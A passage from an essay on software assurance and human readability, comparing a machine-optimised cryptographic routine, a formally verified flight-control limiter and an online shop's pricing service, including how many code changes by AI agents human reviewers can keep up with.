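| Assigning responsibility | Whoever approved the formula and the timing tests | Named engineers and reviewers | The owner of each business rule |
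| Learning from the artifact | Optional | Useful for later aircraft | Necessary for new staff |
| What people must be able to read | The formula | The source and its contract | The code itself |

Suppose the cryptographic routine multiplies very large numbers, and an automated search like CryptOpt's has arranged its instructions for speed. The specification is a line or two of arithmetic, which people can check completely. If someone finds a fault, the developers correct the formula or the tools and regenerate the routine, so they never have to edit the instructions. Logging the routine's inputs would be dangerous because they may include secret keys, so the developers should instead record its exact version and rerun it on public test cases when needed. Once tests of the executable have also shown that its running time does not reveal the key, the assessor can accept a routine that nobody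 understands instruction by instruction.

The flight-control function limits how far a control surface can move. Its output must stay between −25 and 25 degrees and equal the pilot's command whenever the command is within that range. A proof can establish both properties for every command. Suppose the pilot commands 20 degrees and the surface moves only 5. If the recorder shows that the function received 5, the fault lies earlier in the system. If the function received 20 and returned 5, one of the proof's assumptions was false. If it received 20 and returned 20, the fault lies later, perhaps in the motor that moves the surface.

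The investigators can distinguish these cases only if the system recorded both values. Airlines may also fly the aircraft for decades, so engineers who never met the original developers will have to change the function. The assessor should therefore require readable source code and a search for extraneous code, which DO-333 leaves to people. Nobody has to read all the object code if a verified compiler produced it. At Level A, however, somebody still has to account for code that the compiler added, unless the authority accepts the compiler's proof instead.

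The business service calculates prices and discounts for an online shop. Like payroll software, it consists mainly of special cases, so a complete specification would leave people almost as much to read as the code. A few lasting rules are worth proving, such as that no total may be negative and no customer may see another customer's orders. But a program that satisfies these rules can still charge the wrong price.

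People can usually keep up with the reading if the service changes gradually. At 200 lines an hour, 3,000 changed lines a week take 15 hours to read. If AI agents change 3,000 lines a day, the reading takes 15 hours a day, which is nearly two people's full working time. The company could then let agents freely change the code that only affects how pages look, and limit pricing code changes to what its staff can read. The assessor should refuse an opaque version of the pricing code even if it comes with proofs of the lasting rules, because someone will have to find and correct a wrong discount while customers are still placing orders.
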